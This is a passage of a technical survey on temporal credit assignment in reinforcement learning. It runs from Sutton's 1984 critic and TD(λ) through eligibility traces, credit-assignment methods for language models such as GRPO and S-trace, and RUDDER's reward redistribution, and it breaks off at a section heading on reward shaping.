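# Temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning, from Sutton's 1984 thesis onward

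## The delayed-reward problem and Sutton's 1984 thesis

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A chess program that receives a reward only at the end of a game may have made forty moves by then, and the reward alone does not show which of them won or lost the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls linking actions to their long-term consequences a longstanding challenge for the field. Richard Sutton made temporal credit assignment the subject of his 1984 PhD thesis at the University of Massachusetts.

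### Basic concepts

At each step, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is often zero. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. The return G is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

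The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

An agent usually has to estimate these quantities from experience. A Monte Carlo method waits for each episode to end, then averages the returns that followed each state or action. A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly, raising the probability of actions in proportion to the return or advantage that followed them.

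Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. ElFadeel (2024) quotes his observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". This observation covers two questions, which Tavakoli treats separately in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*. The temporal question is when the behaviour that deserves credit occurred, for example which of the forty chess moves mattered. The structural question is which part of the agent produced that behaviour, for example which of a network's many adjustable weights led it to choose the move. An agent can answer one of these questions well and still answer the other poorly.

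### The choice-and-wait task

A very small task can illustrate the temporal question. The agent begins with a forced move to a choice point, where it goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. It must then wait two steps, and it receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the second. The probability that the reward is 1 is 0.8 after left and 0.2 after right. The agent can see during the wait which way it went, and γ is 1.

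At the choice point, Q(left) = 0.8 and Q(right) = 0.2, so V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The advantage is 0.3 for left and −0.3 for right. The forced move and the two waits have an advantage of zero because the agent had no alternative.

A rule that strengthens every action in a rewarded episode would credit the forced move and the waits as much as the choice. A single episode can also mislead, because one left turn in five earns nothing and one right turn in five earns the full reward. The return after a left turn has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so a Monte Carlo average over sixteen left turns has a standard error of 0.1. That error is tolerable here, but in a long task every later choice and chance event adds variation to the return, which makes the effect of one early action hard to see.

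### What Sutton studied

Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the temporal question and left much of the structural one aside. In particular, he did not study how a learning system might develop new features, the elements it uses to describe its situation, and instead had the designer supply them. The thesis grew out of a pole-balancing experiment that Sutton had published in 1983 with his supervisor Andrew Barto and their colleague Charles Anderson. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, presents the thesis as the systematic follow-up to that experiment.

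The thesis consists mainly of computer experiments comparing learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms came from the theory of learning automata, simple devices that shift their choice probabilities after each reward, and others from mathematical psychology and early cybernetics. Sutton also included methods from Arthur Samuel's checkers program and from BOXES, a pole balancer that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built in the 1960s, along with new algorithms of his own. The simplest tasks were two-armed bandits, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of two options and sees the reward at once. The hardest was balancing a simulated pole on a cart. Sutton introduced each difficulty separately before combining them, so he could see which difficulties made each algorithm fail.

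Besides delay, Sutton studied unbalanced reinforcement and misleading generalisation. Reinforcement, an older word for the reward signal, is unbalanced when nearly all rewards are high or nearly all are low, so that even a poor action looks like a success or even a good one like a failure. Generalisation is misleading when two situations share features but call for different actions, so what the learner picks up in one spoils its behaviour in the other. Sutton found that each of these three difficulties could slow learning greatly and sometimes make the learner worse with practice. Comparing each reward with an expected one helped substantially, as did using learned predictions as rewards.

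### Reinforcement comparison

Suppose that an agent in a bandit task keeps a preference h(a) for each action and picks actions with higher preferences more often. The plainest learning rule adds the reward to the preference of whichever action the agent took:

h(a) ← h(a) + α r

The arrow means "becomes", and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each change. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9 and the other always gives 0.8, with α = 0.1. Each try of the better action raises the agent's preference for it by 0.09, and each try of the worse one raises that preference by 0.08. If early luck has left the agent picking the worse action 60% of the time, its preference for that action grows by 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 per trial on average, against 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 for the better one. The agent therefore tends to pick the worse action more often, which makes its preference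 for that action grow even faster.

Reinforcement comparison subtracts an expected reward r̄, the baseline, which the agent learns alongside its preferences at a rate α′:

h(a) ← h(a) + α (r − r̄)

r̄ ← r̄ + α′ (r − r̄)

With a baseline of 0.85, the better action gains 0.005 at each try and the worse one loses 0.005. Any baseline between the two payoffs gives both changes the right sign, so the agent does not need an exact estimate. Kaelbling (1994), in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, still listed Sutton's comparison methods among the good algorithms for problems of this kind.

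Later policy-gradient theory shows that a baseline can also remove a great deal of noise from a true gradient step without changing the step's average direction. Let ∇ be the rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters. A baseline b(s) that does not depend on the action contributes Σ b(s) ∇π(a|s) to the expected update, summed over the actions. This equals b(s) ∇1 = 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the same two payoffs, suppose both actions are equally likely and the only parameter is the log-odds of the better action. Before multiplication by α, the step is half of the payoff minus any baseline, with the sign reversed if the agent picked the worse action. Without a baseline, the steps are +0.45 and −0.40, which average 0.025. With the baseline of 0.85, both steps are +0.025.

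In a task with several states, the baseline has to depend on the state. If the reward averages about 0.9 in one state and about 0.1 in another, whatever the agent does, a single baseline of 0.5 tends to strengthen every action in the first and weaken every action in the second. The natural baseline is a learned estimate of V(s). At the choice point of the choice-and-wait task this is 0.5, so after a left turn the reward minus the baseline is +0.5 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.3, which is the advantage of turning left. But the agent still learns nothing until the reward arrives, and chance events in that one episode still affect the update.

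### The adaptive heuristic critic

Sutton's other mechanism divides the learner in two. An actor chooses the actions. A critic, which he named the adaptive heuristic critic, learns to predict the return from each state. After every step, the critic sends the actor an internal reward r̂, which is the external reward plus the change in the prediction:

r̂ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state and V is the critic's current estimate. Once the critic has learned the choice-and-wait task, its prediction is 0.5 at the choice point and 0.8 during the wait that follows a left turn, so going left immediately produces an internal reward of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, two steps before the real reward. The forced move produces an internal reward of zero.

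Psychologists call a similar effect secondary reinforcement. A sound that reliably precedes food, for example, can itself become a reward. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) credit Sutton with developing the critic for temporal credit assignment and apply a closely related rule to animal learning.

A baseline and a critic can use the same function V(s), which makes them easy to confuse. In a passage of their 2018 textbook that appears in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function used for bootstrapping, which means adjusting one prediction toward another instead of toward the final outcome. A baseline is only compared with the observed return. Bootstrapping introduces bias because errors in the critic's predictions also make the actor's internal rewards wrong.

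### Balancing a pole

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, tested an actor and a critic together in a simulation of a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons 50 times per simulated second. A trial ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The external reward is −1 at failure and 0 at all other times. The controller has no model of the physics. A decoder sorts the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity, into 162 "boxes", and the controller's only information about the state is the current box.

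Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, rebuilt the system at a Michigan research institute and set out its rules. Each box i has an actor weight w and a critic weight v. The actor pushes right if the weight of the current box plus some random noise is zero or more, and left otherwise; the noise makes it try both directions. The critic's prediction V(s) is simply the v of the current box. After each step both weights change in every box:

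v(i) ← v(i) + α′ r̂ x̄(i)

w(i) ← w(i) + α r̂ e(i)

The quantities x̄ and e are eligibility traces, fading records of recent events. Each step multiplies every trace by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and then adds 1 − λ to the critic's trace x̄ for the current box. The actor's trace e works the same way, except that a push to the left subtracts 1 − λ instead of adding it.

In this example of an early failure, all weights are still zero, with λ = 0.8, α′ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. The pole tips over as the controller passes through boxes A, B and C, one step in each, pushing left every time. At failure there is no next state to predict from, so r̂ = −1 + 0 − 0 = −1. The critic's traces are 0.2 for C, 0.16 for B and 0.128 for A, so their predictions fall to −0.1, −0.08 and −0.064, respectively. The actor's traces are negative because the pushes went left, so multiplying them by r̂ = −1 gives positive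 weight changes. These make a push to the right more likely in all three boxes, most of all in C. The program then resets the cart, the pole and the traces but keeps the weights.

In the next trial the pole swings from a box with a prediction of zero into C. No failure has occurred, but r̂ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.095, so the actor receives a small penalty for what it had just done. If the pole then recovers from C to a safe box, r̂ = 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1, and the actor receives a reward even though the task's external signal is never positive. After many failures the prediction for C approaches −1. A failure from C then changes little because the critic already predicted it, and most of the penalty goes to the move that led into C.

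BOXES had no such signal between failures. As Politis and Licata describe it, each box stored a direction of push and the time from entering the box until failure, and the program kept whichever direction had lasted longer. It therefore learned only when it failed, and its learning slowed as its balancing improved. By their account of the Massachusetts results, after roughly a hundred trials BOXES averaged about 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds of simulated time, before failure. The system with the critic balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or twenty minutes, before the end of its hundredth trial. Michie and Chambers's own program had reached 72,000 steps after 600 trials. The gap between the two Massachusetts results does not measure the critic's contribution alone, because BOXES also chose its actions differently.

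In the Michigan replication, Politis and Licata's system passed 10,000 steps without failure in its 28th trial, and runs with other random seeds gave similar results. They also reported an error in the Massachusetts program. Once they had corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single sampling interval and the system could not learn. They solved this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres, and noted that more frequent sampling would also have worked. The time a pole takes to fall grows with the square root of its length, so theirs took about six times as long to fall. Their result supports the learning mechanism, but on an easier problem, and it does not confirm the original figures.

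Selfridge, Sutton and Barto reported in 1985 that practicing an easy version of the task could help a system learn a harder one. They also added constraints, such as pole positions to avoid, and the system had to adapt without being told how.

The 162 boxes also made the task easier because only one is active at a time, so what the system learns in one box cannot generalise misleadingly to another. Anderson (1986), in a dissertation from the same group, turned to multilayer networks, which can learn their own features. When Anderson later applied such networks to pole balancing, with continuous measurements instead of boxes, they needed around 8,000 trials on average, compared with about seventy for the system with ready-made boxes.

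### Predecessors

The idea of learning from changes in prediction predates Sutton's thesis. Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored board positions with a weighted sum of features. It looked ahead from a position, scored the positions it could reach, and adjusted its weights to move the earlier score toward the later one, without waiting for the game to end. Samuel's rule had no separate term for reward, so he fixed the weight on piece advantage to direct learning toward winning. Sutton adapted Samuel's method to reinforcement-learning tasks to compare it with his own algorithm, which did better in the simulations.

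Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, also names Ian Witten, who published a rule of this type for an adaptive controller in 1977, and John Holland. Holland's bucket brigade works in a system of competing if-then rules. When a rule becomes active, it gives part of its strength to the rules that helped activate it, so over many episodes a final reward passes back along the chain. The traces come from Harry Klopf's proposal that a neuron seeks out some inputs and avoids others, and that its recently active connections stay open to change for a short time. Barto's group took its elements from that proposal. By 1988 several programs had used the same principle with some success, but Sutton still considered such methods poorly understood.

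## Temporal-difference learning, eligibility traces and discounting

In Sutton's thesis, the critic had to predict the results of behaviour that the actor kept changing, which made it hard to tell why the critic worked. In 1988, Sutton removed the actor and studied prediction alone. In this setting, the learner observes a sequence of states that it cannot influence and estimates how it will end.

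A temporal-difference (TD) method compares each prediction with the next one, whereas a conventional method compares it with the final outcome. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that Saturday has a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday raises the chance to 75%. A TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made, but a conventional method makes no change until Saturday, when it raises or lowers the prediction depending on whether it rained.

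### From the final error to TD(λ)

Take an episode that passes through states s₁ to sₘ and ends with a return G, with no earlier rewards and γ = 1. A Monte Carlo method changes its weights w, the adjustable numbers behind its predictions, by

Δw = α Σₜ [G − V(sₜ)] ∇V(sₜ)

The gradient ∇V(sₜ) measures how much V(sₜ) changes as each weight changes. If the learner keeps a table with one weight per state, the gradient's component is 1 for the weight of sₜ and 0 for the others.

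The final error is also the sum of all the changes in prediction from step t to the end, because the middle terms cancel:

G − V(sₜ) = [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [G − V(sₘ)]

Put this sum into the first formula and group the terms by the step k at which each change in prediction occurs. With G standing in for V(sₘ₊₁), the result is

Δw = α Σₖ [V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)] × [∇V(s₁) + … + ∇V(sₖ)]

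Sutton called this procedure TD(1). Its total weight change over the episode equals that of the Monte Carlo method, but the learner can compute each term as soon as it observes the next state, and it needs to store only the running sum of gradients instead of every past state.

TD(λ) makes that running sum fade. With rewards and discounting included, the learner does three things at each step:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

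e ← γλ e + ∇V(s)

w ← w + α δ e

The TD error δ has the same form as the internal reward in the thesis, and e is the eligibility trace. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the trace does not decay, which gives TD(1). With λ = 0, only the current state's prediction changes, and it moves toward the next prediction alone. Over an episode, a single visit to a state changes its prediction by α times the weighted sum of the TD errors from that step on, where the error k steps after the visit has weight (γλ)^k.

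In the choice-and-wait task, let all predictions start at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and let the agent go left and receive the reward. The TD error is zero until the last step, where it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The predictions afterwards are:

| State | TD(0) | λ = 0.5 | TD(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forced move | 0.5 | 0.50625 | 0.55 |
| Choice point | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.55 |
| First wait | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
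| Second wait | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

TD(0) takes four such episodes before the reward affects the first state's value estimate. TD(1) updates every state's estimate after a single lucky episode, but this moves the first two estimates away from their true value of 0.5.

The choice of λ trades bias against variance. Once the predictions for the waits are correct, TD(0) moves the prediction at the choice point toward 0.8 after a left turn and 0.2 after a right turn, so its target has a standard deviation of 0.3. The Monte Carlo target is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, because it includes the chance event at the end. But if the prediction after a left turn is still 0.5, the TD(0) target is biased, averaging (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 instead of 0.5. With λ between 0 and 1, the target has some of this bias and some of the extra variance.

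### The random-walk experiments

Sutton tested the method on random walks along a row of five states. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The outcome is 1 if it leaves on the right and 0 if it leaves on the left, so the true values of the states, from left to right, are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1.

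In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. In the second, it went through each walk once, starting from predictions of 0.5. With the best learning rate for each λ, the error was lowest at about λ = 0.3 and again highest at λ = 1.

The first result is possible because the experiment measured distance from the true values. The Monte Carlo method gives the smallest possible squared error on the training walks, but a close fit to ten walks can reflect a lot of chance variation. Sutton proved that TD(0), under repeated presentation, converges to the maximum-likelihood predictions, which would be exactly right if the true transition probabilities equalled the frequencies in the data.

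Sutton's board-game example shows how the Monte Carlo method and TD(0) differ. Suppose a learner has records of ten games that reached a certain bad position, and nine of them ended in defeat. In the one victory, a position that occurred in no other game came just before the bad one. The Monte Carlo method gives this novel position a value of 1, since the only game that contained it was a win. TD(0) settles on 0.1, since the novel position led to the bad one, from which one game in ten was won.

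Computing the maximum-likelihood predictions directly for n states takes memory proportional to n² and computation of up to order n³ each time they are revised. TD(0) approaches the same predictions with memory and computation per step proportional to n.

With only a single pass through the data, TD(0) no longer performs best, because it carries information back only one state per episode. A moderate λ carries information back faster while picking up less of the noise in the final outcome than full reliance on that outcome would. Sutton noted that a learner could instead store each episode and work through it backwards, though this means waiting for the episode to end.

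### What the convergence theorem assumes

Sutton also proved that TD(0)'s average prediction converges to the true values when it keeps receiving new episodes. With a constant learning rate α, individual predictions keep fluctuating around the average. The theorem requires a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one, and every episode must eventually end. Predictions must be weighted sums of features, and the states' feature vectors must be linearly independent, so that the learner can set each state's value without changing the others. The learning rate must be small enough, and the learner must apply its changes at the end of each episode. The theorem does not cover an actor that changes its policy as it learns.

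Sutton conjectured that the result held for λ between 0 and 1, and Peter Dayan proved it in *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ* (1992). Dayan also showed that TD(λ) still converges when the features are linearly dependent, though not to the least-squares fit. He showed too that a slightly modified version of TD converges with probability one, rather than only on average.

### Accumulating, replacing and other traces

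In the TD(λ) rule above, the trace of a state grows by 1 at every visit. If γλ = 0.9 and the agent visits a state on two successive steps, the state's trace reaches 1.9. This accumulating trace can mislead an agent that tries a wrong action several times before it finds the right one, because the repeated mistake can receive more credit than the single correct action.

Satinder Singh and Sutton proposed a remedy in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (1996). A replacing trace is reset to 1 each time its state is visited. When the training data are presented repeatedly, TD(1) with accumulating traces converges to the average of the returns after every visit to a state, while TD(1) with replacing traces converges to the average of the returns after only the first visit in each episode. The every-visit average is biased because an episode that keeps returning to a state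 contributes many related returns. The first-visit average is unbiased and has lower mean squared error in the long run. Replacing traces also learned faster and depended less on the choice of parameters in the Mountain Car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) attributes the accumulating trace to a 1981 paper by Barto and Sutton and lists several later forms. Off-policy traces, from 2000, let an agent learn about one policy from data produced by another. They multiply the trace by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. The Dutch trace of 2014 falls between accumulating and replacing traces. All of these traces fade with time, and later critics objected that recency is a poor guide to relevance.

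### Discounting and traces

Both γ and λ reduce the effect of distant events, and the trace decays by their product, but only γ, the discount factor, is part of the goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight. An agent with this discount factor should prefer an immediate reward of 0.4 to a reward of 1 after 100 steps, however well it learns.

The trace parameter, λ, affects only how the agent learns its predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the trace after 100 steps has fallen to (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the first reward barely changes the prediction for the state 100 steps earlier. But it also changes the predictions for the states in between, and later episodes carry those changes back to the early state. In a Markov task with a table of values, the early state's prediction still approaches the full discounted value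 of 0.37. However, the 2019 paper on RUDDER, a method that moves rewards to earlier steps, proves that TD corrects its errors exponentially more slowly as the delay grows.

Designers sometimes lower γ to reduce the noise in long returns. This can speed up learning, but it also changes the problem to one in which later rewards count for less. Lowering λ reduces noise without changing the problem.

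### When bootstrapping misleads

Sutton described a case in which TD fails. Suppose the bad position in the board game usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when it follows the novel position. The Monte Carlo value of 1 for the novel position is then correct, and TD(0) incorrectly lowers that value toward the bad position's. Sutton conceded that such cases cause more problems for TD than for conventional methods, but expected the order of states to be helpful more often than misleading. A designer can fix this case by splitting the bad position into two states, according to which position came before it.

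Hidden information causes the same problem. Suppose the agent in the choice-and-wait task cannot see during the wait which way it went. Both directions now lead to the same waiting state, with a value of 0.5. The TD error after either choice is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so with λ = 0 an actor never learns to go left. With λ = 0.5, the final error of +0.5 or −0.5 still reaches the choice, two steps earlier, with a weight of 0.25. The final error averages 0.3 after a left turn, so the choice receives 0.075 on average, which is a quarter of the true advantage and has the right sign. With λ = 1, it receives the full 0.3.

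In *On Reinforcement Learning of Control Actions in Noisy and Non-Markovian Domains* (1994), Pendrith argued for keeping traces and dropping TD. He compared five learners on the pole-balancing simulation with added random noise. One was Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, which moves Q(s,a) toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. At the highest noise level, Q-learning was about three orders of magnitude slower than BOXES. Pendrith's Q-Trace, which adds credit from complete returns to Q-learning, learned far faster than Q-learning and balanced the pole about as reliably. When he removed the TD part, the resulting method, P-Trace, was about as fast as Q-Trace and only slightly less reliable.

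Pendrith suggested that a prediction passed through many noisy intermediate states might pick up more noise at each one, though he had not analyzed this mathematically. He also built a four-state task in which the final reward depends on the starting state, which the learner can no longer see when it makes its last move. P-Trace earned the most reward on this task, Q-learning earned the least, and learners that combined traces with TD were in between.

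These experiments are mainly evidence against one-step TD. Pendrith noted that TD(λ) should handle hidden state better as λ approaches 1, although he expected any λ below 1 to remain inferior to a pure trace method. Since TD(1) makes the same total changes as a Monte Carlo method, a designer can raise λ when the state leaves out something important. In the random walk, however, where the state is complete, λ = 1 performed worst.

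### Uniform credit in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to solve problems and carry out long tasks. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the text so far is the state. One standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the model. It uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates each token's advantage as the sum of the TD errors from that token on, weighted by powers of γλ. The critic is also a large network, which takes a lot of compute to run and is hard to train well.

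Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without the critic. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program checks each one. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. It applies that advantage to every token in the answer, so if a correct answer contains a false step that the model later corrected, the tokens in that step also get 1.73.

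This is a Monte Carlo method with a baseline, much like reinforcement comparison. Uniform credit is right on average, because a token with no effect on the outcome appears in good and bad answers alike, so its updates tend to cancel. But it adds noise, which grows with the number of irrelevant tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that DeepSeek's R1 model used about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition. When models act as agents, using tools or browsing the web, an episode often contains between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes the episode fail, dozens of sound actions after it can receive the same penalty.

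*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found across 1,547 papers on long tasks that a single final reward becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. It also warns that the signals used in training and evaluation may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress.

### Restoring finer credit

Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reintroduce eligibility traces without a critic in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked answers. They show that PPO's update, apart from clipping, is a sum of TD errors multiplied by eligibility traces. Clipping cancels a token's update once the token's probability has changed by more than a set limit since the model wrote the answer. In GRPO(λ), an earlier method, clipping also cancels the credit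 that the token would receive through its trace. Their method, S-trace, lets later tokens that are still within the limit pass credit back to it. S-trace gives this extra credit only to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next.

The mathematics tests measured pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. S-trace beat GRPO by 1.80 percentage points on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 6.17 points on one with 4 billion. It beat GRPO(λ) by 2.32 and 0.87 points, so ordinary traces did slightly worse than GRPO on the smaller model. S-trace has no critic, so it has no TD errors to show where an answer improved or went wrong, and it uses the whole answer's advantage at every token. Its finer credit therefore depends on uncertainty being a good sign of importance. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) had similarly given noisy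 frames of the video game Ms. Pac-Man zero weight in a value learner's traces.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) returns to TD errors to train a process reward model, a second model that scores each of an agent's actions. Earlier methods obtained the training scores by restarting the task from the point after each action and playing it out many times. AgentPRM computes them from TD errors and GAE along the episodes it already has. It also learns how much each action improves on the previous one.

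The agent then uses the scores to choose among candidate actions. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest search, AgentPRM completed 76.0% of tasks in the simulated shop WebShop, against 54.5% for a model that scored only the chance of eventual success. It also led in the crafting game TextCraft, by 56.7% to 44.3%, but the two were almost equal in the grid world BabyAI, at 89.8% and 89.1%. Xi and colleagues report more than eight times the compute efficiency of their baselines. The model also learned to score progress, so the gains do not come from TD alone. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different method, also called AgentPRM, that computes its targets from rollouts.

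Another approach combines episode-level and step-level credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which computes two advantages for each step of an agent's task. The episode-level advantage compares whole episodes, as GRPO does. The step-level advantage compares the later returns of steps that began from the same observation, which isolates the local choice but often uses only a few examples. GACA gives the step-level advantage more weight when the model had assigned the agent's response a low probability compared with its other responses in that episode.

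On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.88% success with GACA, against a published 72.8% for GRPO. This gap exaggerates the benefit, because episode credit alone reached 85.94% in the GACA researchers' own training set-up. Step credit alone reached 84.60%, and the best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.05%. The researchers trained one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint, so small differences may not be reliable. When they randomly shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each episode, success fell to 88.54%, below the best fixed mixture.

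## RUDDER: moving the reward to the steps that earned it

TD and Monte Carlo methods leave the reward at the end of the episode and differ in how they pass its effect back. In *RUDDER* (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards"), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proposed moving the reward itself to the steps that earned it. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. RUDDER determines where the reward should go using a long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and can store information from earlier steps. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-author of the paper, co-invented the LSTM.

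### Two costs of delay

Arjona-Medina and colleagues motivate RUDDER with two results about delayed reward. For TD, they assume that every estimate starts at zero and that reward comes only at the end of an episode. One-step TD then carries the reward back one step per episode and multiplies it by the learning rate each time. The first change to the estimate k steps before the last one is therefore α^(k+1) times the reward. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, that is one hundred-billionth of the reward. An eligibility trace reaches the early step within the same episode, but by then it has decayed to (γλ)^k.

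"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" concludes that TD needs exponentially many updates as the delay grows. But the proof gives only the size of the first change to an estimate, and later episodes add to that change. If an agent always passes through the same chain of states and receives the same reward, then with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate ten steps back is halfway to its true value after a little over 100 episodes. The exponential claim is about agents that take random routes, and the proof does not count the updates they need.

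The problem with Monte Carlo methods is noise. A chance event late in an episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier state and action that can lead to it. If each state has c possible predecessors on average, connected at random, one noisy state affects about c states one step earlier, c² states two steps earlier, and so on. This exponential growth stops once the noise reaches nearly every state at a given step. After that, the total number of affected states grows only linearly with the delay. Discounting would reduce both problems, so the analysis focuses on tasks with γ = 1.

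### Paying for changes in the prediction

Q(s,a) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. Delay makes the second part hard to estimate, so RUDDER tries to make that part zero. An agent can then learn Q by averaging the rewards that directly follow each action.

The LSTM trains on completed episodes. It processes the states and actions in order and, after every step, predicts the total return of the episode. RUDDER gives each step a reward equal to the change in this prediction, counting the prediction before the episode as zero. At the end it adds a correction equal to the actual return minus the last prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel, so these rewards and the correction always add up to the actual return.

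In the choice-and-wait task, a perfect predictor gives 0.5 after the forced move, then 0.8 after a left turn or 0.2 after a right turn, and does not change during the waits. The payments are:

| Episode | Forced move | Choice | First wait | Second wait | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Left, reward 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
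| Right, reward 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Right, reward 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

In every episode, the reward for the choice equals its advantage. The chance event at the end affects only the correction, which averages zero after either turn.

Sutton's critic also produces 0.3 for a left turn, but because it bootstraps, it must learn accurate values for the waiting steps before it can evaluate the choice correctly. The LSTM is trained mainly on the actual return. Its late predictions are the easiest to correct because little randomness remains by then, and correcting them trains the network to store the early event that explains the outcome. In one artificial task, RUDDER found the right policy before the LSTM's predictions were accurate enough to use as a value function.

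The LSTM still has to learn from noisy outcomes. In the choice-and-wait task, it estimates the 0.8 from the same left turns as a Monte Carlo method, with the same standard error. RUDDER helps more in larger tasks, where the LSTM can recognise patterns that recur across many episodes.

### What the theorems guarantee

Redistribution leaves the total reward of every episode unchanged, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the optimal policies stay optimal (Theorem 1). This holds however inaccurate the LSTM's predictions are.

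Bad predictions can still slow learning or mislead a simple learner. Suppose the LSTM's prediction changes one step late, so that it predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 when the agent turns left. The reward of 0.3 now goes to the first wait, and the turn gets none. An agent that averages only immediate rewards would then find no difference between left and right. It would also have to estimate later rewards, which RUDDER was meant to make unnecessary.

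Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of later payments is zero after every step. By Theorem 2, this happens exactly when the expected payment for step t is

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

where both values come from the original task under the current policy. Theorem 3 adds that the average payment for an action then equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state. That amount is the same for every action in the state, so the advantages do not change. The Q-values do change as the policy improves, so the LSTM has to keep learning.

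The redistributed rewards are not Markov, because they depend on the previous step as well as the current one. A step with a Q-value of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.3 if the previous step's Q-value was 0.5, but 0.6 if it was 0.2. The theory therefore uses a wider class of tasks, sequence-Markov decision processes, in which the states are Markov but the rewards need not be.

### Explaining away

An LSTM can predict the return accurately and still assign the reward to the wrong step. Suppose an agent must pick up a key early in an episode to open a treasure room at the end. In a Markov task, the state has to record whether the agent holds the key. The LSTM can then predict the return from the last state without using the pickup, so its prediction jumps only at the end and the reward stays where it was. This is the explaining-away problem, in which a later state accounts for the reward and the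 action that caused it gets no credit.

RUDDER addresses this by giving the LSTM the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves. The record of the key changes only when the agent picks the key up, so the LSTM has to store the event at that moment, and its prediction changes then. The theory assumes that the differences are statistically independent, which does not hold in many tasks. For Atari games, the LSTM received the full current frame along with the pixel differences, so explaining away could still occur. The researchers blamed explaining away for a poor result in Double Dunk.

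### The comparison with reward shaping

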